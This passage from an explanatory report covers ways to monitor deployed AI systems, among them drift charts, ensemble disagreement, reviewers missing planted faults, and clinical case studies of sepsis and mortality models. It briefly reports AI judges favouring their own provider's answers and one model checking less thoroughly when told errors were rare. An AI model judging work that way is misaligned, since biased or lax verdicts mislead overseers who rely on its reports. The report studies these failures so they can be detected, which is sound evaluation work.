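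To monitor the tools' answers, they used a version of CUSUM that allows for each patient's age and sex. Suppose a tool normally reports a finding in 10% of patients of a given age and sex. If the odds of reporting it doubled, the tool would report it in 18% of them. A positive result for one of these patients therefore adds $\ln(0.18/0.10) \approx 0.6$ to a running total, and a negative result subtracts about 0.1. A total that keeps growing suggests that the tool has started to report the finding too often. A second chart checks in the same way whether the odds have halved.

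Most findings were stable, but one tool's charts signalled three changes and the other's signalled one. Luis and colleagues set each chart's threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm but did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. If each tool had reported 20 findings, for example, there would have been 80 charts and four false signals on average, the same as the total number of signals they observed. The study had no planted faults and no ground truth, so it can't show whether any of the four signals was right or whether the platform missed something.

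The platform also tracked how often four readers at each trust accepted the AI's output over ten sessions. Agreement was stable at the first trust. At the second, the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83%, although no individual reader's CUSUM chart crossed its limits. The readers may have come to rely on the tool too much, or they may have learned when it was reliable. As with the override rate, only ground truth could distinguish these explanations.

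### Five extra models for detecting brain bleeds

Using other models' predictions is another way to check an answer without ground truth. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that performance estimates based only on a model's own outputs get worse when the data change, because the change amplifies the model's biases. It gets better estimates by adding the predictions of a second, more general model.

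Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM) in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. They trained five models of different designs to look for bleeding in brain scans, then counted how many agreed with a commercial tool on each of 2,919 scans. The method requires no access to the tool's inner workings, which vendors rarely share.

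| | All five agree with the tool | At least one disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 1,479 | 848 | 2,327 |
| Tool is wrong | 138 | 454 | 592 |
| Share wrong | 9% | 35% | 20% |

The tool was wrong four times as often when at least one model disagreed with it as when all five agreed, so agreement helps predict whether the tool is right. If a hospital flagged every case with any disagreement, the check would have a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 64%. But in 138 cases all five models agreed with the tool's wrong answer. In 21 of these, the patient had a bleed that the tool and all five models missed, usually because it was extremely subtle. The other 117 scans had no bleed, but many contained something that looked very much like one.

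Flagging every disagreement would create too much work, so the researchers used stricter rules, which differed for positive and negative results. Warnings were worthwhile at every prevalence they tried when the tool reported a bleed, but their value depended on how common bleeds were when it reported none. In that case, at a prevalence of 30%, warnings could improve accuracy by 3.4% with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. At 5%, the possible improvement fell to 0.4% and the false-alarm rate rose to 1.4%. These gains assume that radiologists would correct every error the system flagged, which the experiment didn't test.

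EMM also needs labelled data for training, although it can then run without ground truth. The team trained the five models on 18,370 labelled scans, and a hospital would need a new labelled set for each task. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably in part because some groups were under-represented in the training data.

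The experiment shows that disagreement can identify doubtful scans. Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking agreement over time to detect when a tool has got worse, but they did not test this. Tracking agreement would probably detect a faulty update that affected only the commercial tool. If a new scanner caused all six models to make the same errors, agreement could stay high while accuracy fell.

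### Testing for change and for loss separately

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* would keep these two questions apart with the two tests described earlier, one for a change in the data and one for a loss of performance. Formally, the first looks for evidence against the hypothesis that the data have the same distribution before and after deployment:

$$H_0: P_{\text{before}} = P_{\text{after}}.$$

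The second looks for evidence against the hypothesis that any loss of performance, $M$, is within the hospital's tolerance, $\tau$:

$$H_0: M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{after}} \le \tau.$$

The reason to separate the two tests is that the first can fail when the second passes. With enough data, the first test will detect even a trivial difference, so a large hospital would get constant alarms if it treated every detectable change as a loss. The second test responds only to losses the hospital has said it cares about.

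The second test can require a lot of labels. Suppose the council found 96% of 1,000 answers correct before a change and chose a tolerance of two points. After the change, officers marked 400 answers and found 92% correct. The measured loss is four points, but a loss that large could plausibly arise by chance if the true loss were only two. The council therefore could not conclude at the 5% level that the loss exceeded the tolerance, although it could have if officers had found 91% correct.

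Failing to reject the hypothesis therefore does not prove that the system is fine. For dangerous uses, it would make more sense to require evidence that the loss is below the tolerance instead. With 92% correct in 400 reviews, the assistant would fail that test too.

The order of the tests also matters. The paper proposes testing for a change in the data first, then testing performance if there is one. The first stage includes testing for concept drift, which requires correct answers for recent cases. An organisation that saved money by testing only the inputs would miss the 1 April rule change and so never test performance. A small random audit at fixed intervals avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an alarm.

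The proposal is a position paper and reports no trial in a working hospital. It does not cover generative models, which it says pose further problems because their outputs vary and they can invent facts. It also warns that tests become less sensitive when each case contains many variables, as a medical image does.

### From simulated changes to live use

In a simulation, researchers decide what changes and how often. They can therefore measure a monitor's sensitivity, but not the share of its alarms that will be correct in live use. That share also depends on how often harmful changes occur, which an organisation can learn only from records of live use. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful changes and gives a false alarm in 5% of months without one. If half of the months in an experiment contain a harmful change, about 95% of alarms will be correct. If a harmful change occurs in only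 one month in 50 in live use, about 27% will be correct.

Artificial changes also tend to be simpler than real ones. *KAISEN* introduced each change at a known point, and Badea and colleagues applied predefined alterations to the same images. In a hospital, a new scanner might arrive in the same month as a flu outbreak and a change in referral rules. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* observes that research on estimating performance has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

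Retrospective data are real, but researchers usually clean them first. Kore and colleagues started with 527,887 X-rays and removed more than half, including those with incomplete records and those from imaging devices outside the ten most common. This is reasonable for an experiment, but a live monitor would receive all of those images, and an unfamiliar device is one of the more likely causes of problems.

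Old records can't show how people would have responded to an alarm either. Nobody in the FAMOS study had to decide whether to switch a tool off, and Luis and colleagues did not evaluate any corrective action. If false alarms lead staff to ignore a monitor, it will be less useful than its measured sensitivity suggests.

The FAMOS study revealed a practical problem that a purely mathematical simulation would have missed. The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second trust's data too late, so they could report on images and AI outputs for only one of the two trusts.

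## Experiments on how well people and AI judges find faults

The calculations for the council's 400 monthly reviews assumed that its officers' labels were correct and that its AI judge's sensitivity was known. Experiments with planted faults can test both assumptions.

### Physicians approving drafted replies

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked them to edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained serious faults, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a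 stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 physicians missed each fault, and only one corrected all four. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

For each faulty draft, at least four of the 20 physicians edited the text but left the fault in, since at least 65% missed the fault and between 35% and 45% sent the draft unchanged. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful checking would have included these edits.

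These results are for physicians approving drafts, who want to answer the patient and move on. Biro and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads may have contributed to the missed faults, and that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most drafts were sound. An auditor should do better, having no message to send and looking specifically for faults. The experiment can't show how much better, and its main figure is rough because it comes from only 20 physicians and four faults.

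### Programmers checking at their own pace

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. Participants could take their time and moved on only when satisfied with the result. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made an automatic check fail. In the other two it had a silent fault, meaning that the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

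Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught the fault, averaging 4.1 when they had and 3.5 when they hadn't.

The share of faults fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a single figure for "human sensitivity" means little without a description of the faults. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

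Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone on repairs, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent fault came straight after a task with a failed check, participants caught it 12 of 24 times. When one correct task came in between, they caught it 1 of 11 times. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

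Haste therefore can't fully explain why people miss faults. But the programmers still had a product to finish, unlike an auditor, and reviewers do much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It probably helps that a clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what the patient said. *For the record* adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

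The programmers' results are a reasonable pessimistic case for the council. If officers caught only 39% of wrong answers and marked 1% of sound ones as wrong, a true fault rate of 4% would appear as 2.5%, and the council would think it was close to its limit of 2%.

### Why people miss rare faults

Both experiments had far more faults than most deployed systems produce. Four of the physicians' 18 drafts were faulty, compared with one in 25 of the council's conversations. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly through visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In these studies, people miss about 10% of targets when targets are common and 30% to 40% when they are rare, a difference called the low-prevalence effect.

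People could miss more because they get worse at recognising targets or because they become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It describes a searcher by $d'$, the ability to tell targets from everything else, and $c$, how much evidence the searcher wants before reporting a target. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{share of targets found} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right).$$

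A searcher with $d' = 2.56$ and $c = 0$ finds 90% of targets and gives false alarms on 10% of the other items. If $c$ rises to 0.78 while $d'$ stays the same, the searcher finds only 69% of targets, but false alarms fall to 2%. Among 1,000 items with 20 targets, misses rise from two to six and false alarms fall from 98 to about 19. The searcher makes far fewer mistakes in total, so the change is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad. In an audit, though, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a second officer can correct a false alarm but nobody looks again at a missed fault.

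*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, $c$ rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while $d'$ showed no reliable change. Radiologists and security officers were affected about as much as novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

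The effect was also larger when researchers told people after every item whether they were right. With few targets, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Auditors seldom get immediate feedback, which is one reason to expect a weaker effect in audits than in many laboratory studies.

Lapses of attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most missed rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help.

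All of this evidence comes from experiments with pictures. An officer reading about housing benefit has no fixed target and has to know the rules, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

### Planted cases, second readers and checklists

Adding known targets is one of the few remedies that have worked. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 more displays with a T among the ordinary ones and revealed the answer after each. Students then found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that the researchers had planted more often.

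Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. The council could similarly plant wrong answers in each month's batch. It would have to plant several kinds of fault, since officers might otherwise get better at finding only one kind. It would also have to leave the planted faults out when it calculates the fault rate. The council could then directly measure how many planted faults each officer catches.

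Other remedies have worked less well. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Some studies of second readers found a benefit, and others found none. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped in one set of seven experiments, which included pairs of people searching together. The bursts also increased false alarms.

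*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen, similar to a checklist, that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A council that introduced a checklist and asked officers only whether they liked it could easily conclude that their accuracy had improved when it hadn't.

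Blinding, which means hiding who or what produced an output, is common in studies that compare AI systems. Both comparisons with clinicians described below hid the models' names, but neither included an unblinded group, so they can't show how much blinding improves reviewers' judgement.

### Reviewers who change their criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people revise their criteria as they grade a language model's outputs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also lists users' changing ideas of correctness as one difficulty in checking AI agents.

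One possible cause is that people's standards shift when what they are looking for becomes rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. If the same happened in an audit, officers might start to mark clumsy answers as wrong as wrong answers became rarer. The measured fault rate would then stay at 4% even though the assistant had improved.

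This widening hasn't appeared reliably in visual search, where removing feedback mostly removes people's reluctance to report targets. It is hard to predict which pattern an audit would follow, because officers both search for faults and decide what counts as one. The council could find out by mixing 30 answers from last year's audit into this month's batch without telling the officers. If they now reject five answers they accepted last year, and the rules haven't changed, they have probably become stricter.

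### How closely AI judges agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges in health. Only some of the studies compared the judge with experts in a way that allowed the results to be summarized.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts on which judge and expert agree | 13 | 66% to 96% | 83% |
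| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

As with sorting the council's post, raw agreement can be misleading when faults are rare. The council's judge, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, gives the right verdict on 94.4% of conversations. A useless judge that never flagged anything would be right on 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

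$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.944 - 0.886}{1 - 0.886} \approx 0.51.$$

A judge that agrees with experts no more often than chance would predict has a kappa of zero. Li and colleagues cite a case in which a judge agreed with experts on 80% of verdicts but had a kappa of only 0.59. An organisation that validates a judge should therefore ask for its sensitivity and specificity, or at least its kappa, along with the percentage agreement.

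Agreement tends to be highest for narrow questions. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an AI judge and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 specific criteria, although all the answers came from one model. Li and colleagues report 89% agreement in a study that checked 13,290 separate statements about patients' hospital stays, and 73% for the more subjective criteria in mental health counselling. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) mentions another mental health study that found very little agreement, and suggests that the study's ten-point scale and broad criteria may have been the cause.

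Finer scales don't necessarily help people either. *CQA-Eval* (2025) found that distinctions such as "agree" versus "partially agree" made ratings of clinical answers less consistent without adding anything useful. The council would probably do better to ask its judge whether an answer states the current savings limit than for a quality score out of ten.

The evidence on clinical summaries is mixed. Li and colleagues report in their review that Croxford and colleagues found AI judges agreed strongly with people on summaries of several documents. Vasilev and colleagues found that AI judges were poor at detecting repetition, incoherence and invented facts, and sometimes matched experts less well than BERTScore, an older program that measures how similar two texts are. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on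 only some of eleven criteria. A judge with a good overall score can still perform poorly on some criteria, so each criterion needs its own validation.

Judges can also do well on ordinary cases and badly on unusual ones. Li and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but 0.24 after researchers altered them. This matters for monitoring because a validation sample drawn from a normal month contains few of the unusual cases that are most important to catch.

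### How closely experts agree with each other

A judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret unless we know how often experts agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of AI answers to questions in their own specialties. Two physicians who saw the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for most criteria, but only 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the answer.

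Experts agree much more on simpler tasks. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators agreed with an average kappa of 0.80, and 27 of 54 AI judges reached a human level of agreement. A panel of AI judges, sometimes called a jury, can match experts better than other experts do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury's scores for diagnosis, reasoning and safety were closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second human panel's were. However, the second panel scored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300, so the size of the jury's advantage is uncertain.

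The reviewers' expertise also matters. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two AI judges and a group of crowd workers with experts who rated the same summaries. The judges agreed with the experts much more than the crowd workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, both the judges and the crowd workers agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. Agreement was much better when the researchers estimated fluency from the judges' internal activations instead of their stated scores, so the activations contained useful information that was missing from the scores. If the council replaced a benefits officer with an untrained temporary worker, it might save money but get worse labels than the AI judge produces.

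### Length, leniency and related models

Feng and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to three AI judges. The answers came from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, and from the three models that acted as judges. The judges generally agreed with physicians about which system was best, but ranked the rest differently. The table shows the average correlation between each judge's ranking and the physicians', where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

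| Judge | Correlation with physicians' ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 |
| All three combined | −0.07 |

With only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent systems changes the correlation on one criterion by a third, so the exact figures are fragile. GPT-5.5 scored low partly because it strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem. Voting cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, but not those that most of them share.

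The physicians may also have been biased toward longer answers. Every system came out ahead on accuracy in the comparisons where its answer was longer. The longer answers may have been more accurate, or their detail may have impressed the physicians, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. If people and AI judges both overrate long answers, validating the judge against people will not reveal the bias.

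In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether judges notice overconfident advice. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. AI judges from the models' four providers scored all 200 replies, and clinicians scored 50 of them without knowing which model wrote each one.

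The judges accepted 66% to 84% of those 50 replies, while the two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. Every judge was therefore more lenient than the stricter clinician, but at least one accepted fewer replies than the other clinician. Some of the deletions were unsuitable, for example because the question could still be answered. When Afrasyab kept only the 28 replies to suitable prompts, the gap between the judges and the clinicians' consensus grew from 21 to 29 percentage points.

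Judges also tended to give higher scores to models from their own provider. After Afrasyab adjusted for each judge's general leniency, the difference was about ten percentage points for GPT-5.5, and excluding each model's own-provider judge changed which model appeared safest. The experiment was small, with four judges and four models, but the direction of the effect is consistent with what Feng and colleagues found.

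Li and colleagues report that AI judges also tend to favour the first of two answers, fluent writing and an assertive tone. Showing each pair in both orders deals with the order bias, and hiding the model's name may reduce favouritism, though a judge could still recognise a familiar style. In one study they cite, judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. If many tenants write in languages other than English, the council should validate its judge in those languages too.

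AI reviewers, like people, may check less when they expect few faults. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written financial briefs and could look up figures in company accounts at a stated cost. It looked up more figures when the researcher told it that errors were more common. Telling the council's AI judge that the assistant is "usually accurate" might therefore make the judge less thorough, although this experiment tested only one model.

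### Dividing the work

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose dividing the work of checking AI in health among three methods. They would use all three to assess accuracy, safety and usefulness before and after release.

| Method | Work it suits | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with fixed answers | Testing basic medical knowledge cheaply and in bulk | Questions are simpler than real ones and may have leaked into training data |
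| AI judges | Scoring large numbers of free-text answers against written criteria | Judges may favour long answers or their own, and can reproduce errors in human labels |
| Expert review | Complex cases, topics without a consensus, local practice, and deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe answers | Review is slow and costly, and experts disagree |

They recommend choosing a judge from a different model family than the system it checks, and validating it against expert labels. They also warn that two physicians commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more in a rating task, so an expert's verdict needs checking too.

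One proposal for saving experts' time is that several independent AI checks could clear low-risk outputs automatically and send uncertain or risky ones to clinicians. This is a framework rather than an experiment, and its weak point is the assumption that the checks are independent. If they all overlook the same fault, the output goes through without a clinician seeing it. An organisation that uses this arrangement still needs to audit a random sample of the cleared outputs.

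### Faults that both checks miss

The experiments suggest which check suits each kind of fault. Some entries in the table are inferences because few studies gave people and AI judges the same planted faults.

| Fault | Human reviewers | AI judges | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement contradicts a document | May overlook it in fluent text | Often reliable on specific statements, if they have the right document | An AI judge, or a program for simple facts |
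| Something important is missing | Often miss it | Often too lenient | A written list of what each answer must include |
| The advice is out of date | Most physicians missed outdated vaccine advice | Miss it if their own information is equally old | An officer who tracks rule changes and updates the judge |
| An error is typical of one model family | May notice it if they know the subject | Judges from the same family may share it | A judge from another family, plus expert review |
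| Advice is correct in general but unsuitable for this person | Specialists may notice, but often disagree | Less reliable than on narrow questions | Two specialists who mark it separately |

A fluent answer that leaves something out is probably the most worrying case, because neither people nor AI judges are good at noticing the omission. If the assistant correctly explains who qualifies for housing benefit but doesn't mention the application deadline, an officer and an AI judge may both accept the answer.

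How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same faults. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of faults that each check misses, and $r$ the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

$$m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Suppose the council's judge misses 20% of faults and an officer reading the same conversations misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, 8% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 14% do. If the officer misses everything that the judge misses, 20% get past both, and the officer's review finds no additional faults.

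An officer who sees that the judge has passed an answer may read it less carefully, which would increase this overlap. The council should therefore hide the judge's verdict until the officer has marked the answer, as Afrasyab did with the clinicians.

The order of the checks matters too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates case reviews for a US food assistance programme. AI flags some cases, and people carry out ordinary reviews of the others. Ordinary review can still find an error that the AI missed, but if a reviewer fails to correct an error that the AI flagged, the case gets no further review. In the simulation, these failed corrections harmed the combined approach more than missed flags did. A random audit should therefore include some cases that a reviewer has already handled.

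To measure how much the two checks overlap in what they miss, the council can plant 100 known faults of several kinds, then count how many get past both checks and see which kinds they are. The faults that the checks find in normal use aren't enough to measure this. Suppose there are 100 faults, the judge finds 80, and the officer finds 60 of the same 80. The council would see 80 faults and conclude that the judge had missed none, because neither check found the other 20.

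## Studies of systems in use

Studies of deployed systems can show whether the problems that researchers create in experiments also arise in ordinary work. Researchers don't control what changes in a deployed system or when, so these studies are usually better at detecting a decline than at explaining it.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model in 2021. It had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed 67 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its flags were correct, which means it wrongly flagged about 240 patients for every 33 it correctly flagged.

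According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the sepsis model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models in general did worse in outside tests than in the company's own. A hospital therefore can't rely on the supplier's figure or on another hospital's.

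Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had just switched to it. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare both on the same patients. The new version performed better at all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, however.

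For each health system, the researchers found the score at which the new model flagged 60% of the septic patients in the study. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows marked with an asterisk.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
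| Sensitivity among patients in the study* | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Septic patients left out because the model had no usable score in time* | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity with those patients included | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Thresholds don't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more septic patients than it did with a threshold of 14. The hospital with the best AUC didn't have the most reliable flags. MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon, but a larger share of its flags were false alarms because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

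The last two rows show how much the results depend on which patients are counted. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. This is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but a hospital that wants to know how many septic patients get a warning should include these patients, because they got no warning.

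The study also confirms what the simulations suggested about rare events. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but wouldn't make each alert more accurate.

One weakness is that doctors could see the alerts. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could look correct partly because it had prompted those orders. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

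Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided the problem by running the new version of its sepsis prediction model without showing anyone the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates those predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis over 198,494 visits.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
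|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same in every row. A monitoring plan therefore has to keep its definition of ground truth constant, because a change in the definition could look like a change in the model.

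The mix of patients matters just as much. In two thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and the model can easily rank them as low-risk, which raises the overall AUC. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, since such an order often means that the doctor already suspects sepsis. Leaving out predictions made after the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no such difference.

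Neither study was designed to test whether the model saves lives. Both were also too short to provide much evidence about slow decline in its performance. Dutta and colleagues found no drift, but their study covered less than six months.

### A cancer model that missed more patients during the pandemic

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model called Conversation Connect to predict which cancer patients will die within 180 days. If the predicted risk is 10% or more, the system prompts the doctor to consider talking to the patient about their wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments from January 2019 to December 2020.

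Before the pandemic, the model failed to flag 41.0% of appointments with patients who went on to die within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it failed to flag 57.5%. The patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate had stayed similar.

The likely cause is a change in the model's information about them. The model uses 159 variables from the previous six months of each patient's records, including blood tests. During the pandemic, more patients had appointments by phone or video and fewer had blood tests. The share of appointments with no recent test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without a recent test and 14.0% for those with one. Some of this gap is probably justified, since healthier patients need fewer tests. But a very ill patient who stayed at home to avoid infection could also get a low predicted risk.

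A summary of the published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) did not markedly decline. A hospital that tracked only AUC, a measure of discrimination, might therefore have missed the drift. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports a similar pattern in research models that predicted deaths after surgery. The trade-off between precision and sensitivity became much worse on pandemic data, while the AUC of some models hardly changed. The prompts at Penn depend on whether a patient's risk is above 10%, so the hospital needs to track sensitivity at that threshold.

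Sensitivity takes six months to measure, because the hospital has to wait to see which patients die. The share of appointments without a recent blood test and the share that the model flagged as high-risk can both be measured sooner, and both changed in the same period. The flagged share fell from 34.7% to 28.2%. Neither change proves that the model got worse, but together they would have justified an early review of patient records.

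Penn's result seems to contradict the Canadian X-ray experiment, in which the pandemic changed the inputs but left the measured AUC almost unchanged. The results may differ because an X-ray classifier still gets a full image of each patient, whereas Penn's model depends on how much care a patient has recently received. The average AUC in the X-ray experiment may also have hidden a failure like Penn's. Data drift is therefore a better warning sign for some systems than for others, so an organisation needs to know how its own system uses the data.

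Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that a routine check uncovered the decline. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. The article puts the decline at seven percentage points but does not name the metric. The rise in missed appointments in Parikh and colleagues' preprint is more than twice as large, so a report on drift should name its metric.

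The study covers one cancer centre before and after one event. The researchers adjusted for earlier trends, but many things changed in March 2020, so they can't fully isolate the effect of missing blood tests. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a model used across the US veterans' health service. It partly addresses this problem by measuring drift separately before the pandemic and during its first year, which makes it possible to distinguish slow decline from a sudden shock.

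### Monitoring without outcomes at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has a model called Control Tower that predicts which inpatients need palliative care (care to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness). *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of two years of monitoring the model.

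The team had planned to record whether each patient later received palliative care, but that required a separate data system, and other work took priority. Without ground truth, the team tracked the model's predicted probabilities, its 126 input variables, how often each input was missing, and the number of predictions per day.

Four people, not including the model's developer, took turns monitoring the system, each for a month at a time. They checked a dashboard on Mondays, to catch anything that had gone wrong over the weekend, and on Thursdays, to leave time for repairs before the next weekend. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong.

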